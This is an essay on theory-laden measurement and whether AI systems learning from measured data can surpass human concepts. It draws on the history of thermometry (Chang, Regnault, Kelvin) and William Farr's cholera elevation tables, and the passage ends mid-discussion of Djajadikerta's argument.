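# Theory-Laden Measurement Data and the Claim That AI Can Learn Past Human Concepts

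## What it means for measurements to depend on theory, and why it matters for AI

Theory-ladenness is the dependence of an observation, or of a whole dataset, on assumptions held by the people who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) gives the example of a thermometer. A doctor who takes the reading as the patient's temperature relies on claims about how that kind of thermometer behaves under those conditions. If one of those claims is false, the reading is misleading, even if the doctor has never thought about the claim. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1950s about how far the problem extends. The question matters for AI because some researchers expect systems that learn from measurements of the world, rather than from human writing, to get beyond human ways of thinking.

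David Silver and Richard Sutton make the strongest form of that case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error. They imagine a system that learns to reason from the thoughts and expert answers of an earlier age. With material from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem through animism, the belief that things have spirits. With material from 1,000 years ago it might have reasoned in theistic terms, from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics, and from 50 years ago in terms of quantum mechanics. On their account, people got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments, observing the results and revising their principles. A system that only imitates human thought has no such check against the world, and Silver and Sutton predict that it will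 become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Physicists have not given up quantum mechanics, so Silver and Sutton seem to count today's best physics as another way of thinking that data might overturn.

Silver and Sutton also argue that when human experts score a system's proposals in advance, the system cannot discover a strategy that those experts undervalue. They therefore want rewards to come from measured consequences, and they list many candidate signals. Several companies are building automated laboratories based on much the same reasoning. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports that Silver repeated the argument in a Heidelberg lecture, where he showed a film of a baby picking up toys as his model of a learner.

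The evidence so far comes mostly from games and formal mathematics. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking system. These are real achievements, but chess requires no measurement, because the board position is the whole state of the game and the program gets it without an instrument. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of this kind did not move from simulation to open-ended problems in the real world.

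Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, has the same hope for biology, and expects future therapies to come from pattern recognition over new biological measurements, such as the thousands of proteins in human blood, rather than from a human-like understanding of science. But people decided that proteins were worth measuring and that blood was a good place to look for them.

People choose what to measure, build the instruments, process and filter the readings, and often attach the answers that a model should learn. Their concepts, categories and questions therefore shape the data before any learning begins, and a system trained on numbers may inherit this human framing just as a system trained on text does, only less visibly. The philosopher Helen Longino, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls it a "naïve fantasy" that data are simply the facts of the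 world speaking to us. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, apply the point to machine learning. They argue that each "ground truth", the reference answers researchers use to train and test models, is only one of several that different choices could have produced. They also note that researchers who want models to surpass human experts often have only those experts' answers to train and test them with.

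The experiments that led physicists from Newton to quantum mechanics depended on human choices from start to finish, yet they overturned the ideas of the people who ran them. The objection is too broad as stated, because it would rule this out. Some kinds of dependence on theory must limit a learner less than others, and we need to work out which.

### Three ways that theory gets into an observation

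The argument that observation depends on theory was originally aimed at a view of science that philosophers associate with Francis Bacon. *Hanson on observation* (Feser, 2025) describes this as the view that science should begin with observations free of theoretical preconceptions. Norwood Russell Hanson challenged it in 1958 by arguing that what people already know affects what they perceive. He wrote, "Observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Disambiguating the theory dependence of observation thesis*). Four years later, Thomas Kuhn took up the idea and cited an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards in the wrong colour. Shown a black four of hearts, for example, people reported the normal red card, and they needed repeated exposures before they could describe the card correctly.

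Arthur Worthington's study of milk drops is a better example because he eventually broke the habit. In 1875 he set out to study how a drop splashes on a hard surface. He lit the drop with a flash and drew the image left on his retina. His splashes were symmetrical. In 1894 he switched to photography and found irregular splats. The camera corrected an error that nineteen years of trained looking had not, which supports Silver and Sutton. But when Worthington went back to his old drawings, he found that they already included some lopsided splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents.

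Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that theory also determines what the words in an observation report mean. Someone who thinks heat is a fluid called caloric and someone who thinks it is the motion of molecules may both write "temperature" but mean different things. In practice, people who disagree about the theory can often still use the same numbers. Joseph Priestley added nitric oxide to a gas held over water and took the change in the water level as a measure of phlogiston, the substance he thought burning things release. Antoine Lavoisier learned the test from him and kept reporting the same water levels after deciding that they indicated oxygen.

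A neural network trained on those water levels would need neither word, but it would still depend on somebody's judgement that the numbers belong in the same column. Climate researchers merge evidence from ice cores, tree rings and sea captains' logbooks into joint datasets, and each method derives temperature differently. A model given one column headed "temperature" cannot account for these differences unless someone also supplies the source of each value.

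Pierre Duhem made the point about instruments half a century before Hanson. In his 1906 example, a visitor to a laboratory finds a physicist watching a spot of light that a mirror on a swinging iron bar reflects onto a scale. When asked what he is doing, the physicist says he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. He can't see the resistance, so he infers it from the spot of light using a theory of electricity and magnetism, and his number is only as reliable as that theory.

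The chain can be much longer. In functional brain imaging, a scanner sends magnetic pulses into a person's head and picks up radio signals from protons there. Algorithms estimate blood oxygen from the signals. Researchers then use assumptions about where blood flows after neurons fire to estimate brain activity from the oxygen levels, and software shows the estimates as colours on a map. The radio signals are the instrument record, meaning what the device stored before anyone interpreted it. The coloured map is derived data, which researchers computed from the record using models and assumptions. An AI system could learn from either, but human choices shape the map much more than the record.

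Feyerabend imagined equipment that registers a quantity and tests a theory with no human perception involved. This is close to routine with AI. Hanson's worry about perception then mostly doesn't apply, except where people label data by eye. Duhem's worry about the instrument still applies fully, and it matters most for a system trained on measurements.

### Data, phenomena and the people who make data

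James Bogen and James Woodward thought that philosophers had spent too long on perception. In *Saving the Phenomena* (1988), they separate data from phenomena. Data are the records an experiment produces, such as photographs, readings and test scores. Phenomena are the stable, repeatable features of the world that data provide evidence for and theories explain.

Their simplest example is the melting point of lead. An experimenter who measures it repeatedly, with a sound thermometer and the same sample, gets slightly different readings. To estimate the melting point from them, the experimenter assumes that the errors have many small causes, which are independent, are about equal in size, raise the reading as often as they lower it, and add together. If so, the readings should follow a roughly normal distribution, and their mean is a good estimate of the true value. The experimenter reports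 something like 327.5 degrees, plus or minus 0.1, though quite possibly no single reading was 327.5. No theory of molecular structure could predict any one reading, because each depends on the purity of the sample, the workings of the thermometer and how quickly the observer noticed the metal starting to melt.

The same paper also gives an example from particle physics. In 1973 physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, took about 290,000 bubble chamber photographs and judged that roughly 100 of them gave evidence of weak neutral currents, a kind of interaction that a new theory required. An American laboratory used electronic detectors and counted 8 of some 330 records in a crucial run as evidence. The two sets of data had little in common but supported the same conclusion, which is a good reason to think the effect was real. Woodward (1989) adds that serious errors about phenomena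 usually come from uncontrolled background factors or from mistakes in statistical analysis and data reduction, and seldom from poor eyesight or biased observation.

The distinction matters for machine learning because a model can fit its data without finding the phenomenon. It may instead rely on a quirk of the apparatus or the processing, if that quirk helps predict the training set. Högberg and colleagues cite a study of openly available MRI datasets whose makers had applied processing steps without documenting them. These steps, rather than anyone's worldview, framed the data, and they made the problem artificially easy. Performance fell by 47% when researchers tried the model on newly collected scans.

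Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who has studied how biologists share data, disagrees with Bogen and Woodward's view that data stay tied to the experiment that produced them. Her *What Counts as Scientific Data* (2015) defines data by their use, as anything that researchers take, at a given moment of inquiry, as evidence for a claim that interests them. On her view, data have no truth-value of their own and are not simple pictures of the world. "Data" means "things given" in Latin, but Leonelli argues that people make data, and that archivists and database curators must do much further work to make them portable. *Data journeys in the sciences*, a 2020 collection that she edited with Niccolò Tempini, includes a complaint that fits AI well: when people treat data as ready-made, they focus on the sophisticated algorithms and overlook the labour behind the dataset.

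Her account gives some support to the hope of learning past human concepts, though it can sound discouraging. If people can prepare data for use in new settings, the data can also be used outside the framework in which they were collected. Babylonian observers recorded eclipses on clay tablets to make astrological predictions. Modern researchers have used those tablets to work out constraints on why the Earth's day is getting longer, a question the Babylonians were not asking. They could do this because the tablets contained the information they needed and because they knew enough about how the records were made to remove the old assumptions. The philosopher Nora Boyd describes this as rewinding, in which later scientists use good documentation to go back through the processing of a result and redo it with different assumptions.

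### How a laden observation can still refute a theory

If every measurement rests on theory, testing a theory risks being circular, because the theory could be used to justify trusting the instrument whose readings then support it. The usual solution is to rely on measurements whose background theories are independent of the theory being tested. As Kosso (1998) writes in *Observation*, background theories may influence every observation, but the theories behind a given observation need not include the one it tests. For example, a telescope depends on optics, but observations made with it can still contradict a theory of planetary motion.

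Ian Hacking worked the idea out for microscopes in 1981. An electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, and these could be real bodies in the cell or an artefact of the machine. A fluorescence microscope, which works by quite different physics, shows the dots in the same arrangement in the same specimen. It would be a preposterous coincidence if two unrelated processes produced the same false pattern. Allan Franklin, who studies the history of experimental physics, added practical checks, such as calibrating an apparatus on something already known or confirming that it reproduces the artefacts it should.

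Scientists cannot always make a measurement independent of the theory it bears on, and sometimes they proceed without that independence. Albert Michelson built an interferometer with two arms at right angles to measure how fast the Earth moves through the aether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light waves. He took the aether's existence for granted in his design, and he also assumed that the arms kept their length. As the apparatus turned, the light's path should have varied with its alignment to the Earth's motion, shifting the interference fringes. The expected shift did not appear, and physicists came to read the result as evidence against the aether.

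Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment has the same structure. Millikan believed that electric charge comes in equal units and described his results in those terms, but his readings could have shown no stable unit. In both cases, the test is a real one if the result could have gone against the assumptions.

Some designs fail that standard. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd describes a researcher who studied orgasm in female stumptail macaques with equipment set to start recording when a male's heart rate rose. Most such orgasms in that species occur during sex between females. When Lloyd pointed this out, he said that he knew, and was interested only in the important ones. Collecting more data with that equipment could not have corrected him, because it was not set up to record sex between females.

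Gravitational-wave astronomers face a subtler version of this problem. They use models built on general relativity to pull a signal out of the noise, and then want to use that signal to test general relativity. One check is to subtract the modelled signal and see whether the remainder looks like plain noise. Another is to estimate the source's properties separately from the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal. If the theory were badly wrong, the two estimates should disagree.

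This supports a good part of Silver and Sutton's case, because measurements made within a framework can count against it. But a learner can find from data that something is wrong long before anyone has a better concept to replace the old one, as happened with the aether. After Michelson and his colleague Edward Morley published their null result in 1887, Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald kept the aether by supposing that moving bodies contract by just enough to hide the expected effect. Einstein's theory, which did not need an aether, came in 1905.

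### Five points at which people shape a dataset

"Human framing" covers a lot of separate decisions, and they differ in how much harm they do. They enter a dataset at five points.

1. The quantity. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle in front of the same pendulum. The Aristotelian, who sees a stone struggling to fall, would record its weight, the height to which someone had raised it and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Neither notebook would hold the other's data.

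2. The instrument. Somebody settles its resolution and sensitivity, where it stands, how often it takes a reading and what sets it off. Budgets and the equipment to hand have a large say in this.

3. The processing. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 in the 1990s because computers of the time had limited resources. Thousands of classifiers since then accept only the tiny format, so users still shrink new, sharper scans to fit.

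4. The selection. On 16 April 1912 Millikan recorded a second oil drop and wrote "Publish" beside the data. He later calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out.

5. The labels. A label is a category or score that people attach to a data item as the answer a model should learn to give. One much-used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous on the authority of a field guide. Its makers put species of unknown edibility in with the poisonous ones and kept no note of which they were.

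The MNIST and mushroom cases come from Högberg and colleagues, and neither involves anything as broad as a paradigm. Limited computing power explains the MNIST choice, and reasonable caution explains the mushroom one. The objection to Silver and Sutton is weakest when it relies on every such choice being a deep conceptual commitment.

The five also differ in how easy they are to reverse. Recovering a quantity that no one measured, or a detail too fine for the instrument, requires new measurements. Researchers can reverse processing and selection only if someone kept the instrument record. Labels are often the easiest to change, since new experts or later events can provide new labels for the same items.

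### What a record leaves out and what a learner cannot use

Arguments about AI and human concepts tend to confuse two limits. An information limit comes from what a record leaves out, as with the macaque recordings, and no learner that uses only that record can overcome it. A concept limit applies when the information is in the record but the categories, labels or training goal keep a learner from using it. Worthington, whose own drawings included lopsided splashes, had a concept limit.

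A result from information theory called the data-processing inequality makes the information limit exact. Let W be the state of the world, D the record and M the model that comes out of training on D. The mutual information I(W;D) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about W on average. In symbols it is H(W) − H(W|D), where H(W) is the uncertainty about W to begin with and H(W|D) is what remains once D is known. The inequality is

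I(W;M) ≤ I(W;D).

The model cannot contain more information about the world than the record it learned from.

A litmus test shows how a measurement can limit what a model learns. Suppose a liquid is equally likely to have a pH of 2 or 4, so there is one bit to learn, and a technician records the colour of litmus paper dipped in it. The paper turns red in either case, so the information the data carry about the world, I(W;D), is zero. The information a model trained on those data has about the world, I(W;M), is therefore also zero, however large the model. If we add two alkaline possibilities, pH 10 and pH 12, which both turn litmus blue, and make all four equally likely, there are two bits to learn. The colour supplies one of them, whether the liquid is acid or alkaline, but no model trained on the colours can learn the other, which distinguishes pH 2 from 4 or pH 10 from 12.

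The proof takes a few lines. The information that D and M jointly carry about W can be split up in two ways:

I(W;D) + I(W;M|D) = I(W;M) + I(W;D|M).

The vertical bar means "given". If the model depends on the world only through the record, then once D is fixed, M carries no further information about W, and I(W;M|D) is zero. The term I(W;D|M) cannot be negative. So I(W;D) is at least as large as I(W;M).

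That proof depends on the model having no other source of information about the world, and real models usually have several. A system given the litmus notebook may also have read chemistry textbooks, or its designers may have built physical knowledge into its structure. Anyone who owns the old field guide can again pick out the mushrooms of unknown edibility, although the dataset alone no longer identifies them. An agent of the kind Silver and Sutton want could also fetch a pH meter, and the inequality would then apply to the colours and meter readings together. This is the best argument for letting AI systems act as well as read archives, though the agent would still be limited to the instruments available to it, which for now people design.

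The inequality limits what can be recovered from the record in principle. It has no bearing on whether a particular learner will recover it, or on what concepts the learner will use. If someone scrambles the record with a reversible code, the mutual information stays the same, but a learner that handled the original easily might fail on the scrambled version.

The bound is also easy to overinterpret. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that classical information theory, taken naively, is clearly wrong about AlphaZero because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. It implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, since the system began with the short rules of a game and a short learning algorithm and used no human games. Their clearest example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Patterns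 emerge that travel and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell without ever needing to notice the patterns, but one with limited power does better to learn what kinds of object there are and how they behave, although no such objects appear in the rules. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, epiplexity, for the amount of structure that a computationally limited observer can extract from data.

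So the information limit does not, in principle, stop a model from forming categories that nobody put into the record. The training goal is more often the obstacle. Högberg and colleagues describe a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and reached 74% accuracy. The investigators then merged the types into 5 broader classes, and a new classifier using the same pixels reached 92%. The images still held whatever distinguished the original 14 types, but the new training goal did not require the model to learn it. Self-supervised learning, in which a model trains by predicting withheld parts of its data, removes this obstacle because it uses no labels. But people still choose what to measure, which instrument to use, and how to process and select the data, and philosophers dispute whether even a self-supervised learner can do without human theory.

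## Temperature and the making of a measurable quantity

Scientists can usually check an instrument against another that works on different principles, but the people who made the first thermometers had nothing to check them against. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang reconstructs how they and their successors dealt with this problem. The history is a good test of Silver and Sutton's hope because a column of temperature readings looks about as free of human ideas as data can be.

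Chang calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means relating to laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, breaks it into four steps. We want to measure a quantity X, here temperature. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, here the length of a mercury column. We need a law to make that inference, X = f(Y), and the simplest candidate is that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. To test the law we would have to compare values of Y with values of X, but we have no values of X until we have a thermometer we trust.

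Switching to another liquid does not help. Suppose a maker marks three thermometers 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. Side by side, they read:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Thermometers that use different fluids agree at the ends of the scale only because their makers set them to. Ernst Mach concluded in 1896 (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*) that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. Gillies, a philosopher of science, has sketched a hypothetical way to avoid the circularity of needing a thermometer to test whether a fluid expands evenly. It starts from the proposed law that rods of many different materials all have lengths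 proportional to their temperature. He does not present this as what happened.

Mercury and alcohol thermometers give the same information, since anyone with a full version of the table can convert one reading into the other. The choice between them only determines which temperature steps count as equal. A water thermometer loses information because water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C and then expands, so two different temperatures can give the same reading, just as litmus turns the same red at pH 2 and pH 4.

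### Boiling water, mixtures and glass

Even the fixed points of the temperature scale were hard to establish. Early choices listed by NYU include the temperature of the cellars of the Paris Observatory and that of congealing wax. In 1776, when the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to address the problem, the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Air pressure explained part of this, but Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that water can also be heated well past its usual boiling point once its dissolved air is removed. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) recounts that De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to remove the air, hardly ever putting it down. The water then reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively.

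The steam above the water proved a more reliable standard than the water itself, given the right pressure and vessel. Chang concludes that "if defensible fixed points do not occur naturally, they must be manufactured." He means that scientists had to find conditions in which the boiling point stayed constant, not that they invented it.

De Luc also tried to find out which liquid expands evenly without trusting any thermometer in between. If he mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points in an insulated vessel, the mixture ought to be exactly halfway. In general, mixing masses m₁ and m₂ at temperatures t₁ and t₂ should give

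t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

De Luc used a scale of 80 degrees. At a calculated heat of 40.0, his mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He declared that nature gave us mercury for making thermometers. By his own figures, though, the mercury reading did not rise quite evenly, since it changed by 5.3 degrees over the top five degrees of calculated heat and by only 4.6 over the bottom five.

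The formula assumes that no heat escapes, and that a given amount of water needs the same heat to warm by one degree whatever its starting temperature. The second assumption is itself a claim about temperature, so the reasoning is circular again. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy both treated heat as a fluid, caloric, but they corrected De Luc in opposite directions. Dalton pointed out that hot and cold water shrink when they mix. He thought the smaller volume had less capacity for caloric, so the same caloric must produce a higher temperature than De Luc had calculated. Haüy thought that some caloric combines with matter and stops affecting temperature, and he concluded that the mixtures must be cooler than De Luc's figures.

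Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to argue for air as the thermometric fluid. He took the pressure P of a gas to be proportional to ρ²c², where ρ is its density and c is the free caloric in each molecule, and its temperature T to be proportional to ρc². P is therefore proportional to ρT. Since volume is inversely proportional to density, the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature. Caloric does not exist, but physicists kept the result as a good approximation.

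Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, avoided relying on theories of heat as far as he could. In results published in 1847, he asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test when they were made of different kinds of glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of Choisy-le-Roi crystal read 360.50 and one made of ordinary glass read 354.00, although both had read 100 at the boiling point of water. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled to different densities and found that they never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to about 340 °C. Thermometers filled with different gases did not always agree this closely. At about 320 °C, one filled with an acidic sulphur gas differed from an air thermometer by almost 3 degrees.

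Air thermometers agreed with one another, as true thermometers must, but this did not prove that air expands evenly. If alcohol thermometers had also agreed perfectly with one another while disagreeing with air thermometers, Regnault would have had no way to choose between them. He also needed mercury thermometers, which he had just discredited, to find the temperature of the small amount of air in the thin tubes of his apparatus, though the resulting error was small enough to tolerate.

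His test still relied on one assumption, that a real property has no more than one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value and thinks that neither logic nor experience can justify it. It is a much weaker assumption than the existence of caloric. But a learner without it would find only that some instruments differ more than others, and would have no reason to treat the differences as errors.

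### Kelvin's two definitions and the loop between standards

Regnault's scale depended on how air behaves, and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted one that depended on no particular substance. In 1848 he turned to Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, in which heat does work by falling from a hot place to a cold one, much as water turns a mill wheel. In an ideal, reversible engine, the work that a unit of heat can do depends only on the two temperatures. Thomson defined a degree as the temperature drop over which a unit of heat does a fixed amount of work. Nobody can build such an engine, so he calculated the scale from measurements of steam, which relied on air-thermometer temperatures. According to the NYU notes on this episode, his scale matched the air thermometer at 0 and 100 but read 180.4 where the air thermometer read 200.

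Carnot had assumed that all the heat that goes in comes out again. James Joule argued that heat and work turn into each other, and Thomson came to agree. In 1854 he gave a new definition, in which the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat an ideal engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives out 300, the hot place has four thirds the temperature of the cold one, counting from absolute zero. Thomson called the assumption behind this scale "more convenient", and the scale agreed very closely with the air thermometer. He and Joule then measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would not cool this way, and they used the results to correct the air thermometer. At 300 degrees the correction was about 0.4 degrees.

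Later physicists turned the correction into a procedure that they could repeat. Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT, with φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³.

Here p is the pressure, v the volume, R a constant, p₀ standard pressure, T₀ the temperature of melting ice, and φ the gas's departure from ideal behaviour. We need T to calculate φ, but T is what we are trying to find, so we start with the uncorrected reading. This works because φ is small, about a tenth of a percent in melting ice at standard pressure. If T is wrong by a tenth of a percent, φ changes by only about four parts in a million. The corrected temperature is therefore far more accurate than the uncorrected reading, and we can use it to recalculate φ. Someone still has to check for each gas that the corrections get smaller.

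Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which people use a flawed standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, traces the sequence back to bodily sensation. People noticed that fluids swell when things feel hotter, built instruments on that basis, and came to trust the instruments over their skin when the two disagreed. For example, a cave feels colder in summer than in winter but is actually warmer.

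It took several experiments to establish the freezing point of mercury. Henry Cavendish designed one that had to assume mercury keeps shrinking regularly until it freezes. According to NYU, Thomas Hutchins put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury at Fort Albany in 1781–82 and got −40 °C. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated junction of two metals, and they also converged near −40 °C.

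The loop continues in the current definition of the kelvin, which rests on the Boltzmann constant, k. According to *SI unit*, a reference page from the international bureau for weights and measures (BIPM), k is exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A rise of one kelvin is thus a rise of that many joules in the thermal energy kT. To help find this number, French metrologists at LNE measured the speed of sound in a gas inside a nearly spherical cavity. They held the gas at the triple point of water, where ice, liquid and vapour coexist, and which the old definition of the kelvin had set at exactly 273.16 K. They therefore relied on the old definition to measure the constant that the new one uses. The BIPM's *SI Brochure* (2019) still gives 273.16 K as the best estimate for the triple point, but now with an uncertainty of about a ten-thousandth of a degree.

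Gavioso (2026) points out that the definition of the kelvin doesn't specify how to measure a temperature. Most laboratories use a practical approximation, the International Temperature Scale of 1990, and Gaiser (2022) gives updated estimates of how far it departs from thermodynamic temperature. Even temperatures recorded in kelvin may therefore contain small, known errors that a later correction could remove.

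### Did the concept make the numbers, or the numbers the concept?

On one reading of this history, the numbers always depended on a concept. Eran Tal and other philosophers who defend model-based accounts of measurement distinguish an instrument's indications, which make up the instrument record, from a measurement's outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indications requires a model of the instrument, the object and the surroundings, and the same indications can support different outcomes under different models. In Regnault's figures, a reading of 354 on a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass corresponds to 350 °C on the air thermometer, while the same reading on one made of Choisy crystal would correspond to about 344 °C.

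Tal also argues that physical measurements become more accurate as the models behind them incorporate more theory. This counts against the view that removing theory improves data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example from chemistry that Thomas Kuhn found. Under Dalton's law, the weights of elements in compounds stand in whole-number proportions, which at first conflicted with some of the best measurements. Chemists improved their techniques by assuming the law. A system trained on the earlier measurements might well have learned their errors rather than the law.

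Bas van Fraassen adds that people had to work out both what temperature is and what counts as measuring it, and could not settle either question first. Chang goes further and holds that "the 'real' values only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization", where operationalization means tying an abstract concept to actual instruments and procedures.

The other reading is that measurement forced people to change the concept. The best evidence is absolute zero, for which early estimates varied widely. William Irvine's version of caloric theory implied that investigators could calculate it from latent heats, such as the heat ice takes in as it melts. Irvine got −900 °F, Antoine Lavoisier and Laplace got values from −600 °C to −14,000 °C, and Dalton got values from −4,000 °F to −11,000 °F. They all had a clear concept and plenty of numbers. If a concept were enough to make measurements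 agree, their values for absolute zero should have agreed as closely as those for the freezing point of mercury.

Isaac bases an argument for realism on this kind of contrast. People can redraw a category when an object doesn't fit it, as astronomers did with Pluto, but they can't change the distance between two numbers. If two readings of the boiling point are three degrees apart, they stay three degrees apart until someone finds conditions in which water boils more steadily. He also points out that different methods, such as those based on the jiggling of particles in a fluid or the charge on oil drops, give nearly the same value for Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole. He concludes that successful measurements pick out fixed points in the world, and that the pattern of distances between them will outlast our theories.

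He is probably right about the points, but Thomson's two scales are a problem for his claim about the distances. The interval from 100 to 200 °C on the air thermometer is about 80 degrees on the 1848 scale and almost exactly 100 on the 1854 scale. Joule's work gave Thomson a physical reason to drop the 1848 scale, but convenience also played a part, and thermometer readings alone would not have settled the choice.

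The second reading therefore holds for which instruments agree and where water boils, and the first holds for the spacing of the scale. The spacing may be the lesser problem for an AI system, because a flexible model could learn much the same regularities in alcohol degrees as in kelvins, though a physicist would find its equations uglier. Even without a concept of heat, the model could also find that the readings of Regnault's mercury thermometers diverged while those of his air thermometers did not, if someone had recorded the kind of glass.

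## William Farr's cholera tables and the choice of what to record

Regnault could discover that the kind of glass affected a thermometer because he recorded which glass he was using. William Farr had to decide what to record on a much larger scale after cholera killed 53,293 people in England in 1849. Farr ran the statistics of the General Register Office, which registered deaths across the country, and he believed that cholera spread mainly through bad air. His *Report on the Mortality of Cholera in England, 1848-49* (1852) gave a mathematical law relating cholera deaths to the height of the ground. The law was fairly accurate, although the theory it fitted was wrong.

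Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, traces that theory to the chemistry of fermentation. Farr thought that a specific, nonliving substance, "cholerine", caused cholera and multiplied in the victim's blood. He believed that people mostly breathed it in, and that it was thickest where the air was full of rotting organic matter. Low, damp ground beside the Thames should therefore have been the deadliest place in London. The river took in most of the city's sewage, and Farr estimated that in summer about four million gallons of its water evaporated each day into the air Londoners breathed.

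### The elevation law

Farr included elevation in his table partly as a substitute for data on drainage. The Sewers' Commission had not finished its underground survey, but the Ordnance Survey had already measured heights, so he used those as a rough guide to each district's natural drainage. For each of 38 London districts he also recorded the number of people per acre and per house, the value of the houses, the poor rate (a local tax that paid for poor relief), deaths in ordinary years and the source of the water.

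Even the count of cholera deaths involved a judgement. Doctors distinguished "English" cholera, a common summer illness, from the "Asiatic" kind. In a passage reprinted in *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, Farr explains that the two merged so gradually that trying to separate them would have been fruitless, and his office counted them together.

When Farr grouped the districts by height above the high-water mark of the Thames, deaths fell steadily with elevation. The last column gives the values from his formula.

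| Height (feet) | Districts | Deaths per 10,000 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 16 | 102 | 99 |
| 20–40 | 7 | 65 | 53 |
| 40–60 | 8 | 34 | 36 |
| 60–80 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 80–100 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 350 | 1 | 7 | 6 |

Farr first noticed that halving the height roughly doubled the deaths, from 17 at 100 feet to 34 at 50. But this could not go on down to the river, because at about 3 feet it would give 544. He therefore added a constant, a, to every height. If c is the death rate at height e, and c′ the rate at a greater height e′, then

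c = c′ (e′ + a) / (e + a).

To find a, he used the rate of 22 at 90 feet and the average of 177 in three districts level with high water:

a = (90 × 22 − 0 × 177) / (177 − 22) = 1980 / 155 ≈ 12.8.

Because the death rates did not fall perfectly evenly, other figures in the series gave different values of a, so he chose 13, an intermediate value. With the 90-foot figures filled in, the formula becomes c = 22 × 103 / (e + 13), or 2266 / (e + 13). He used a height of 10 feet for the lowest band, which gives a predicted rate of 2266 / 23, or about 99 deaths per 10,000, compared with an actual rate of 102.

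The match at 80–100 feet is automatic because Farr built the formula from that figure. The lowest band isn't an independent test either, because it includes the three districts level with high water. Farr then gave his constant a physical meaning. He wrote that if Londoners lived on average 13 feet above the ground, deaths were inversely proportional to the height at which people actually lived.

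The pattern also held in the next epidemic. *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation* (1854) gives early rates of 31 deaths per 100,000 below 20 feet and 3 between 80 and 100 feet. Marylebone, at 100 feet, was the exception with 13. A year later, *Results of the Cholera in 1854* claimed that an insurer could have used the 1849 figures to set premiums for 1854. Insuring £1,000 would have cost £12 for someone living below 20 feet and £2 for someone above 100.

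### Would an AI have found the germ?

In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (2026), Alvin Djajadikerta uses Farr's law as a warning about AI. He accepts that the law reflected a real pattern, because low districts were closer to the contaminated river. He argues that an AI trained on Farr's records could have found subtler correlations and predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but could not have reached the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded such a variable.

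More broadly, he claims that most machine-learning systems learn to reduce their prediction error on a dataset whose inputs and labels people have already defined, which limits the systems to that dataset's vocabulary. He fears "hypernormal science", in which predictions within current theories keep improving while researchers become less able to ask new kinds of question.

The successful forecasts for 1854 support the first half of Djajadikerta's argument. The second half does not separate the discovery that water mattered from the discovery that a living organism in the water caused the disease. No column in Farr's district table measured the air, and one gave the water supply, yet Djajadikerta says that Farr missed the true cause because his data was "organized around air quality".

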